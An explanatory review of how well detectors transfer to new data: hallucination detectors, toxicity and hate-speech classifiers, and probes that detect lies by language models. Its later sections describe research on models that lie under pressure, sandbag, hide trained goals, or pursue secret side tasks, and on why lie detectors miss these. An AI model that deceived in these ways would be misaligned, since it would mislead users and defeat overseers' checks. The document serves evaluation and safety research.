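In HaluEval, a model produced the false answers because somebody asked it to. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared it with datasets of mistakes that models made while trying to answer correctly. They fine-tuned a detector separately for each dataset and also asked a general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge the answers. These are the F1 scores:

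| Dataset | Source of the mistakes | Fine-tuned detector | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | requested | 0.996 | 0.825 |
| RAGTruth | natural | 0.671 | 0.617 |
| TRIVIA+ | natural | 0.663 | 0.694 |

F1 depends on how common hallucinations are, and they make up half of HaluEval but only 29% of RAGTruth and 35% of TRIVIA+. This may explain some of the fall in both columns. The change in the gap between the two detectors is harder to explain this way. The fine-tuned detector leads by 17 points on HaluEval and 5 on RAGTruth, but trails slightly on TRIVIA+, the researchers' own dataset.

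Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, made a broader comparison of 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of these, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer, so a detector may respond to the wording and not to any uncertainty in the model. As a check, the researchers built a baseline that uses only the text of the answers. These are AUROCs with Llama-3.3-70B:

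| Method | HaluEval | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HaMI | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Text-only baseline | 0.98 | – | 0.77 |

DRIFT, the researchers' own method, and SAPLMA, from 2023, are both linear probes. DRIFT's AUROC was 0.42 higher than SAPLMA's on HaluEval, but the two were nearly tied on RAGTruth and HaluBench. When the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions, DRIFT's AUROC dropped from 0.96 to 0.62. A developer who compared the two methods only on HaluEval would have seen a large improvement that almost disappeared on the other two benchmarks.

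The text-only baseline is less convincing than its score makes it look. According to its formula, it measures the similarity between the false answer and the reference answer. A detector in use would have no reference answer, and the formula as written gives both answers in a pair the same score. Turner and Kurzeja's length rule and the six-feature classifier, which has an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval, need only the answer under test, so they are better evidence that the answers can be guessed from their wording.

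On RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which is close to guessing. But their table has two exceptions, at 0.39 and 0.78. The higher score came from a method that measures how much a model's activations vary across several answers, and they do not discuss this result in the text. Most of the methods failed on this dataset, but the one that scored 0.78 is worth testing again.

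The good results on HaluBench are also less reliable than they look. DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged about 0.88 across twelve models, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat the dataset as free of the wording problem. However, Namjoo and colleagues found that 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 examples come directly from HaluEval's question-answering part. On those examples, the six features alone reach an AUROC of 0.971, so the probes may have learned to recognise long answers. SAPLMA's 0.54 on HaluEval is some evidence against this, although the prompt there contained both answers, which makes length harder to detect. Retesting the probes on the other 4,900 examples would help show whether they rely on length.

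### A detector that recognises the task

A detector can score well on RAGTruth just by recognising which task a response belongs to. The three tasks are answering questions, summarising news and describing a business from structured data. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.712. ReDeEP, then the leading detector, scored 0.733 or 0.746 depending on the version, and SAPLMA, another detector, scored 0.704.

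Within a single task, the rule is useless because it treats every response alike. ReDeEP's first version did little better, with AUROCs of 0.636 on answers, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions. Most of its overall score seems to come from telling the tasks apart, which is easy because only the business prompts contain JSON data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their RAGTruth examples as news and question answering. If they left out the business descriptions, that would explain why SAPLMA scored only 0.46 in their tests.

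Dubanowska and colleagues then took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages:

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.485 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |

The linear probe went from leading ReDeEP by 0.063 to trailing it by 0.002, and none of the detectors did much better than guessing. Some of the drop may come from the labels, since people labelled the answers in RAGTruth and another language model labelled those in SQuAD. But detectors also transferred poorly between the three tasks within RAGTruth, where people had labelled everything. Dubanowska and colleagues suggest giving up on a general hallucination detector for now and building detectors for narrower failures, such as answering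 a question about a person the model has no information about.

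## Toxicity classifiers moved to other platforms and definitions

Safety researchers have tested premise 4, that cases elsewhere are of the same kind, for longest on toxicity and hate-speech classifiers. Since 2018, they have repeatedly trained these classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, and the scores have usually dropped. One reason is that the topics and speakers are new, as when a classifier trained on arguments between Wikipedia editors is tested on tweets about football. The share of toxic items can also change, which lowers some scores even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. The two datasets may also define toxicity differently. Improving the classifier can help with new topics, but it can't make up for a different definition unless the classifier is given that definition.

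### One comment, two correct labels

*On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) describes two datasets whose definitions would give the comment "You're an idiot, stop editing this page" different labels. The first contains 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It defines a comment as toxic if it is rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the conversation, so the insult would be toxic. The second contains about 16,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy sorted into racist, sexist and neither, and there the insult would be "neither". If a researcher reduces both sets of labels to "abusive" and "not abusive", the same comment gets opposite labels, each correct under its own dataset's definition.

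Suppose two test sets contain the same 100 comments, 20 of them plain insults like this one. A classifier that sees only the text gives each insult the same answer both times, so it is wrong about each of them in one test or the other. In general,

error on test 1 + error on test 2 ≥ share of comments with opposite labels

A classifier with a perfect score on one of these tests can therefore score at most 80% on the other.

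*From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) found a real conflict of this kind when combining 36 English datasets. Several of them label whether abuse is "targeted". HatEval, a set of tweets about women and immigrants, counts only abuse aimed at an individual, while HASOC also counts abuse aimed at a group. "Immigrants are parasites" is therefore targeted in HASOC but not in HatEval.

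A single tool can also have two definitions of toxicity. Under Jigsaw's public definition, a toxic comment must be both uncivil and likely to make people leave a discussion. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that the people who labelled Perspective API's training data could call a comment toxic if it met either condition.

### Near-perfect scores on 16,000 tweets

Waseem and Hovy's tweets became a popular benchmark, and by 2019 it looked nearly solved. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, by Arango, Pérez and Poblete, contrasted the results in the literature with the difficulty social media companies were having with hate speech. Published F1 scores were above 93%, according to hayul7805's summary of the paper.

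*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) describes how Arango and colleagues re-examined two leading systems and found a mistake in the evaluation of each. The developers of one system extracted features from the training and test tweets together. The developers of the other duplicated tweets from the rarer classes to balance the data, then split it for cross-validation. If each hateful tweet appears three times and a random tenth of the data is used for testing, a test copy has a 99% chance of having another copy in the training data. Both mistakes break premise 1, that the score is a fair estimate of performance on D, so the scores overstated performance even on new tweets from the same source.

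Waseem and Hovy's method of collecting tweets caused a further problem. They searched for slurs and terms that often occur in hateful tweets, and for users who used them frequently, so a few prolific authors wrote much of the hateful material. A random split puts the same authors in training and test, which rewards a classifier for recognising their habits and favourite subjects, such as women in sport, the topic of many of the tweets. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) showed that scores on popular datasets were much lower in realistic settings with less of this bias. The bias was worst in datasets built by searching for particular content, and it had a stronger effect on datasets with more implicit abuse.

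Most of the cross-dataset studies report *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the toxic and non-toxic classes. Yin and Zubiaga's review includes these results:

| Study | Systems tested | Fall in macro-F1 on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gröndahl and colleagues, 2018 | Two neural networks | More than 30 points |
| Arango and colleagues | The two leading systems | About 30 points |
| Swamy and colleagues, 2019 | BERT, a language model from Google | 2 to 30 points |

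The results in the last row vary widely depending on the pair of datasets. Two of the four datasets that Swamy and colleagues used came from similar search terms, and classifiers trained on either did well on the other.

These studies show that the original scores were a poor guide to performance elsewhere, but they don't show that the newer systems lost their lead over older ones. Older and simpler classifiers also did worse on other datasets, so the newer systems may have kept some of their lead.

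### Separating the causes

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko came closer to isolating the three kinds of change. They trained BERT on the Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets from Waseem and Hovy's dataset and a larger one by Founta and colleagues. Macro-F1 was about 0.90 on the tweets and 0.89 on Wikipedia, so by that measure the move cost nothing. The results for each kind of tweet were very different:

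| Kind of tweet | Number | Correct, trained on all comments | Correct, trained without normal comments on Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 27,150 | 94% | 96% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 4,965 | 62% | 67% |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 1,976 | 35% | 40% |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 3,430 | 26% | 30% |
| Normal (Founta) | 53,851 | 96% | 97% |

The average hides the failures because 72% of the toxic tweets belong to the "abusive" class, whose definition is about as broad as Wikipedia's.

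The last column tests the effect of topic. More than half of the Wikipedia comments were about topics such as links, copyright and page edits, which rarely come up on Twitter. Removing the normal comments on these topics improved every row of the table and left the score on Wikipedia unchanged. It also changed the ratio of toxic to normal comments, but in separate tests, changing that ratio improved results on toxic tweets and worsened them on normal ones. Here results improved on both, which suggests that topic has a real but small effect, of 1 to 5 points.

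That leaves most of the racist and sexist tweets undetected. Some of these may be the classifier's mistakes, and others may be tweets that Wikipedia's raters would not have called toxic. Only labelling the same tweets under both definitions could show how many there are of each. The classifier did catch 100% of the racist and sexist tweets on the most openly abusive topic, where the profanity was explicit.

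The share of toxic items can matter much more than topic did here. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, a dataset of English tweets. The model's macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID's test set and 0.431 on English posts from another dataset, MLMA. About a third of the OLID tweets are offensive, compared with 88% of the MLMA posts, though Ren and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to different labelling standards.

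The change in the share of offensive posts alone accounts for an estimated half of the fall in macro-F1. The classifier caught 67.9% of the offensive tweets in OLID, and its macro-F1 there implies a false positive rate of about 10%. With the same two rates on MLMA, its F1 would be 0.80 for offensive posts and 0.42 for the rest, for a macro-F1 of 0.61. Topics, speakers and definitions have to explain the other half of the fall, and this experiment cannot separate their effects. Flagging every MLMA post would give a macro-F1 of 0.47, which is better than the trained classifier's score.

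### HateCheck and a random day on Twitter

Röttger and colleagues released HateCheck in 2021 to show which kinds of text a classifier gets wrong. It consists of *functional tests*, short cases that each check one ability. Some of the harmless cases look a lot like hateful ones. For example, "Saying 'I hate immigrants' is disgusting" contains the hateful sentence "I hate immigrants" but condemns it. A classifier that reacts to hostile words near the name of a group flags both sentences. An ordinary test set may contain too few such harmless cases for flagging them to affect the classifier's average score.

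HateCheck and related studies found this kind of weakness in widely used classifiers. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective API wrongly flags as hateful both replies that oppose hate speech and many *reclaimed slurs*, which members of a group use about themselves. It also misses hate that depends on background knowledge.

Classifiers that pass these tests can still perform poorly on a real platform. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from everything posted on September 21, 2022. The sample had 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and on average 0.7% were hateful. Across all the classifiers they tested, average precision (another name for AUPRC) was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

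Much of that decline comes from the low share of hateful tweets, since precision falls when harmful items are rarer. Random guessing has an average precision equal to that share, so it would score about 0.7% on the random tweets. The classifiers also had to distinguish hateful tweets from offensive ones that attacked nobody's identity, which were at least 2.5 times as common in every language and country. These offensive tweets made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each sample rated most hateful.

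Comparing two classifiers on the same tweets avoids the problem of changing shares. The table gives average precision for Perspective API and the best openly available classifier in five languages:

| Language | Open classifier, academic data | Perspective, academic data | Open classifier, random tweets | Perspective, random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 90.2% | 65.5% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
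| Spanish | 54.9% | 50.9% | 11.6% | 34.1% |
| Arabic | 25.8% | 18.7% | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| German | 64.3% | 53.6% | 19.3% | 18.8% |
| English | 38.2% | 58.9% | 9.0% | 10.1% |

The Indonesian classifier led Perspective by 25 points on academic data and trailed it by 8 on random tweets. The order also reversed in Spanish and Arabic. For platform moderation, those leads were illusory. One possible cause is that developers trained the open classifiers on some of the same academic datasets, which would make their scores there partly in-distribution.

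### Perspective API as the measure of progress

Researchers also used Perspective to evaluate other systems, especially attempts to *detoxify* language models (make them produce less toxic text). Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to filter training data. Some of this research used Perspective first to label the data or select what to remove, and then to score the resulting model.

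In 2021, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind reported that simple methods could greatly improve a model's automatic toxicity score. After strong detoxification, however, human raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained. Suppose a scorer flags 90% of toxic replies and 5% of harmless ones, and detoxification reduces the number of toxic replies from 200 in 1,000 to 10:

| | Before | After |
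|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 40 | about 50 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 18% | 85% |

The model has improved, but the score is now a poor guide to further progress. Suppose another method also leaves 10 toxic replies but avoids the subjects that cause false alarms. If only 1% of its harmless replies are flagged, it will have about 19 flags instead of 59 and will look three times better, although it is no less toxic.

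False alarms are more common for text that mentions certain groups or uses certain dialects. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score, and later studies found that it disproportionately flagged African-American English. A model can therefore improve its score by avoiding those groups and dialects. Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that detoxified models became worse at handling text in minority dialects, and Welbl and colleagues also reported a loss of quality on such text. An automatic toxicity score cannot detect this harm because it does not penalize a model for handling a dialect badly.

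Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without giving users a fixed version to cite. Hartmann and colleagues report that Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing whether models produce toxic text. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity part of HELM, a large benchmark for language models. A developer who scored a new method with the current version and copied an older method's score from a published paper could report a gain that came entirely from the update.

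After December 31, 2026, nobody will be able to rescore old results with Perspective. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. These scores will preserve a record of its behaviour but cannot be used to score a new model's replies. The most widely used open replacement, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and inherits its definition of toxicity. The model behind OpenAI's moderation service, whose name ends in "latest", may change, which could cause the same problem with published comparisons.

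### Classifiers built on large language models

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets has narrowed for some classifiers built on large language models. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, worked with *embedding models*, which turn a text into a list of numbers that a small classifier can use. They trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus, a set of tweets from American extremist groups, and tested on three other datasets. These are macro-F1 scores, with figures for two earlier methods, LAHN and CCL, taken from the original papers:

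| Classifier | Implicit Hate Corpus | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAHN | 80.6 | 64.0 | 49.5 | 64.5 |
| CCL | 77.6 | 66.4 | 63.1 | – |
| Llama3-8B, fine-tuned | 78.4 | 60.1 | 54.2 | 63.4 |
| Jasper embeddings | 81.7 | 73.7 | 63.9 | 80.8 |
| NV-Embed embeddings | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |

NV-Embed beat LAHN by less than a point on the familiar dataset and by 13 to 23 points on the others, so the usual test greatly understated the improvement. It trailed Jasper slightly on the familiar dataset but beat it by 9 points on DynaHate, so a developer who chose between them by their scores on the familiar dataset would have picked the wrong one. Size does not explain NV-Embed's success, because the fine-tuned Llama model is slightly larger and still lost 15 to 24 points. Cheremetiev and colleagues found no mention of the four datasets in the embedding models' training documentation,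 although this cannot rule out contamination.

Whether LAHN's lead over CCL carried over to other datasets depended on the training data. The lead looks illusory in the first comparison, where LAHN scored 3 points higher than CCL on the training dataset but 2 lower on SBIC and 14 lower on DynaHate. The DynaHate comparison is unfair, though, because people wrote its examples to fool RoBERTa, the model on which this version of LAHN is built. With both methods built on ordinary BERT, LAHN led by only 0.2 points on the training dataset and trailed by 3 on SBIC and 7 on DynaHate. When researchers trained both methods on SBIC instead, LAHN led there and on the two other datasets for which both have results.

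Edman and colleagues took a different approach and trained a single language model, Qwen3-4B, on all 36 of their datasets. They then ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on nine datasets covering 17 tasks. Some of these tasks, such as sorting sexist posts into fine categories, have no counterpart in the remaining data, so the overall average mixes new data with new tasks. The table separates them, using averages calculated from the published results:

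| Tasks | No extra training | Tested dataset left out | All datasets included |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |
| The 11 with full counterparts in other datasets | 56.0 | 63.7 | 70.2 |
| The 5 that ask only whether a text is abusive | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 |

On the simplest question, leaving the tested dataset out of training lowered performance by 5 points, far less than the 30-point drop in the early studies. But the experiments are not directly comparable, because Edman and colleagues had dozens of other datasets to train on, while many of the early classifiers were trained on only one.

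Conflicting definitions remained a problem. On HASOC's question about whether abuse is targeted, the model scored 63.4 with no extra training and 44.0 after training on the other datasets. On a HatEval task that includes its own version of this question, the model scored 29.3 without HatEval's training data and 80.0 with it. A model cannot learn HatEval's definition from more data labeled under a different one.

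Putting the definition of toxicity in the prompt might help, and some guardrail models already accept a written policy this way. Edman and colleagues left definitions out because many datasets do not publish them. They also warn that if every example from a dataset came with the same definition, the model could use its wording to recognise the dataset. They suggest paraphrasing the definitions during training to prevent this.

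## Lie detectors tested on kinds of lie they were not trained on

Like "toxic", the word "lie" covers several kinds of behavior. A chatbot may deny knowing something it knows, claim to be human, agree with a user's wrong answer, or hide a goal it learned in training. A detector's score on one of these is little evidence of how well it detects the others, so premise 4, that cases elsewhere are of the same kind, can easily be false without anyone noticing.

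### Errors and lies

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as an assertion that the model believes to be false, and treats whatever the model consistently asserts under no pressure to lie as its belief. By this definition, a chatbot that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is making an error, but one that normally names Canberra and switches to Sydney because someone told it to mislead tourists is lying. TruthfulQA measures only whether answers are true, so it doesn't distinguish lies from errors.

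Researchers who want to label lies therefore have to establish what the model believes. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a question neutrally and record its answer.
2. Ask again under pressure, such as a role to play or a threat of shutdown.
3. If the two answers conflict, treat the second as a possible lie.
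4. Have GPT-5 review the case with the correct answer in view, and remove borderline cases.

The review changed about a quarter of the labels. One reason is that a model's answers vary at random, so an unsure model can contradict itself without lying. Repeating the neutral question reduces this problem. In one test in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) asked each neutral question ten times and kept only those that got the same answer every time.

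### A probe that ranked lies below honest answers

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released the best-known test of lie detectors, Liars' Bench, in 2025. It has seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest replies, all written by the four language models being tested. Its standard linear probe is trained on *instruction pairs*, in which the same statement appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest.

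That probe reads the activations at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B. Al Zami and colleagues trained another by the same recipe at layer 40, the middle of the model. These are the AUROCs of both probes on six of the datasets:

| Dataset | The lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Claims to be human, for example | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | States a falsehood on instruction | 0.95 | 0.97 |
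| Insider trading | Hides a trade based on inside information | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |

Changing the layer fixed one failure but caused another. The layer-20 probe scores 0.59 higher than the other probe on insider trading but 0.82 lower on knowledge reports, so a developer with only one of these datasets could easily pick the wrong probe for the other.

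An AUROC of 0.12 is far below the 0.5 that guessing would give, so the probe's score must track something related to lying in this dataset, but in the opposite direction from the one the probe learned in training.

The wording of the replies is an obvious candidate. In the knowledge reports, 125 of Llama's 139 lies deny knowing the answer, while only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. Suppose a rule gives every denial a score of 1 and every other reply a score of 0. A random lie then beats a random honest answer if the lie is a denial and the honest answer is not, and ties count as half:

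AUROC = (0.899 × 0.933) + ½ × (0.899 × 0.067 + 0.101 × 0.933) ≈ 0.916

So this rule scores 0.916 on the dataset without using any activations. The opposite rule, which treats denials as a sign of honesty, would score 0.084, close to the layer-20 probe's 0.12.

One reversed score does not prove that the probe learned the correlate in training. When Al Zami and colleagues scored the replies along 1,000 random directions in the activations at layer 40, the top 2.5% had AUROCs above 0.926. A direction and its opposite are equally likely, so a similar share should fall below about 0.07. The lies and honest answers in this test differ so much in wording that even a random direction may separate them, with the lies scoring either higher or lower.

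In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes for a different model, Mistral, on a different dataset, DolusChat, which pairs truthful and dishonest replies. Five types of probe at two depths all gave reversed results on the knowledge reports, scoring between 0.12 and 0.19. Repeated reversals are harder to attribute to chance than a single one, because random directions would not all point the same way. However, the ten results are not independent, since they share training data.

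### The same words, true and false

Al Zami and colleagues built a detector that scored well on the knowledge reports by recognising "I do not know", whether or not it was a lie. They had Llama play characters who deny knowledge they have and others who are honest about what they know, then took the average difference between the two groups' activations. The detector's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, was 0.91. It flagged 88% of the lies and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials.

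Only 7% of the honest answers are denials, so this barely lowered the score. To remove the clue, the researchers kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", which left 78 lies and 112 honest answers. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.712, within the range of random directions, and the layer-40 probe's fell from 0.936 to 0.779, slightly above that range.

They also built a direction meant to capture knowledge rather than wording. They gave Llama 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details of real places, each followed by the same scripted denial. The direction is the average difference in activations between the two sets. On replies with matched wording, it beat at least 97.5% of random directions for Llama, Mistral and, narrowly, Qwen, but not for Gemma, for which there were only 34 lies.

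These results suggest, but don't prove, that the activations contain some information about whether a denial is true. The lies and the honest denials answer different questions, which may differ in other ways. AUROC also measures only how well a probe ranks replies. The layer-40 probe had an AUROC of 0.936 but caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

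A similar control showed that a detector of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, relied on a cruder shortcut, which was to recognize the model that wrote the text. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* that the detector caught 89% of cases when the texts came from a mix of models, but 2% when they all came from one model.

### Fine-tuned detectors meet new lies

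A lie detector can easily score high on the kinds of lie it was trained on. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on part of each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the rest of that dataset. Nine of the ten probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993. A standard instruction-pair probe, which was not trained on any of the datasets, averaged 0.689.

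Using the best single pair of instructions, picked on a small validation set, raised the average a little, to 0.721. Picking the best of 23 pairs separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but the researchers chose them after seeing the test results, so some of the gain is luck. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the kind of lie in advance could still gain from a probe matched to it.

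Hopkins and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic's fellowship programme, collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, including false statements made in a public-relations role, deliberately bad chess moves and agreement with a user's mistake. They fine-tuned whole Gemma-3 models as detectors on half of the lie types and tested them on both halves. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. This was barely better than asking the same model about the lie without fine-tuning. Larger models with a prompt alone often beat the fine-tuned detectors.

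Detectors worked best on new kinds of lie that resembled the ones they were trained on. For example, training on one kind of claimed inability helped with the chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

Wrong labels may explain part of this failure. In one setting, a star beside a wrong answer led the model to choose it, and the model then justified the choice without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues labelled the justification a lie, but they point out that the model may have no access to the real cause of its choice, in which case it would be making up a reason without intending to deceive. Where that happens, premise 3, that the labels measure the property the benchmark is named after, is false, and even a detector that tracked belief perfectly would get a low score.

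### Models trained to hide something

Developers most want to catch a model that acquired a hidden goal in training and lies to protect it. Researchers have no natural examples to test on, so they build *model organisms*, models that they train to behave in some hidden way and deny it when asked. But such a model may have learned to recite the denial without believing it is false.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute examined seven existing families of these models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), they trained 13 new ones. To check the beliefs, they kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief, and they tested some of the models on tasks where the belief mattered indirectly. For example, a model trained to believe that the user is a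 woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender, translated "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine "allée".

They then compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models told to lie by a prompt. The Apollo probe learns from instruction pairs. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?". The third detector asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspect reply and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers. None of the three trained on the hidden behaviours. These are median scores:

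| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, hidden behaviours | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, hidden behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The unrelated-questions detector had the best AUROC on prompted lies and the worst on hidden behaviours. Its lead over the Did-You-Lie probe was illusory in both AUROC and balanced accuracy. The Apollo probe is a milder case because it fell 13 points behind the Did-You-Lie probe in balanced accuracy but tied with it in AUROC. A badly placed threshold probably explains much of that reversal.

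A further test used a prompt, with no training, to tell a model to keep the user's gender secret. On this test, the Apollo and unrelated-questions detectors already had balanced accuracy close to chance, so they seem to struggle with this kind of lie however it arises. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so the fine-tuning probably caused its later drop in score.

Another language model that read the suspect's written reasoning did best on the hidden behaviours, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But this judge had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in that reasoning. Some circularity is unavoidable. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that somebody can detect by some means. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims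 about what a model believes, though they may be useful as one tool among several.

### Answers given in character

A model that says the Earth is flat while playing a flat-earther may not be lying in the everyday sense, but von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count the claim as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, because the user gets the same false information either way. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, half from the default assistant and half from 15 characters such as a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's Oceania.

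In the first version of the test, true answers follow an ordinary prompt and false ones follow a character prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second version, the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt. A third test sets truth against obedience. The model has to work out 7 + 6 and answer in square brackets, and the options are "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. These are AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B:

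| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The DolusChat and "did you lie?" probes are almost tied in the first column and 0.57 apart in the second. DolusChat puts truthful and dishonest replies after the same prompt, which may be why its probe held up. However, that probe did worst of all when truth conflicted with obedience.

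The second version is also flawed, because the model would not normally give the true answer while in character, so a probe may be reacting to out-of-place text. The near-zero scores in the last column are clearer evidence that the older probes track whether the model is obeying instructions.

The new probe was trained on simple facts, including questions that the model was instructed to answer falsely, so its perfect score in the last column is expected. Its training data did not include the characters, so 0.976 is a result on unseen cases, although the researchers designed the probe to remove weaknesses they had found in earlier ones. They expect that other misleading correlates remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 with the same character prompt.

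### Training on more kinds of lie

The obvious remedy is more varied training data, and Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give the strongest theoretical support for it in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, such as facts, logic and events in fiction. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but scored only about 0.55 on lies told to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the data, including those lies, did well on every kind. So when a probe fails to transfer, the model may still have a common signal of truth that the narrow training data did not reveal.

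Ying and colleagues tested the common probe with five-fold cross-validation, so its training data included every kind of lie in the test. The result therefore does not show that the probe would catch a new kind of lie. They warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new kinds.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the remedy on a much larger scale. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Its lies are *contextual*, meaning that the transcript contains the evidence against them, such as when a model misreports a tool's output, so the researchers did not need to find out what each model believes. They then tested the probes on agents with a secret side task and on eight model organisms that deny a hidden goal, seven of them from the UK AI Security Institute.

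The studies differ in how new their test cases were:

| Study | Training data | Test data | New kind of case? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | All domains | Other items from the same domains | No | High throughout |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Five datasets | A sixth | Yes | 0.850 on average |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Half of the lie types | The other half | Yes | 0.70 to 0.75 |
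| Hollinsworth and colleagues | FIBS | Agents with a secret side task | Yes | Up to 0.987 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | FIBS | Denials of a hidden goal | Yes | 0.63 to 0.997 |

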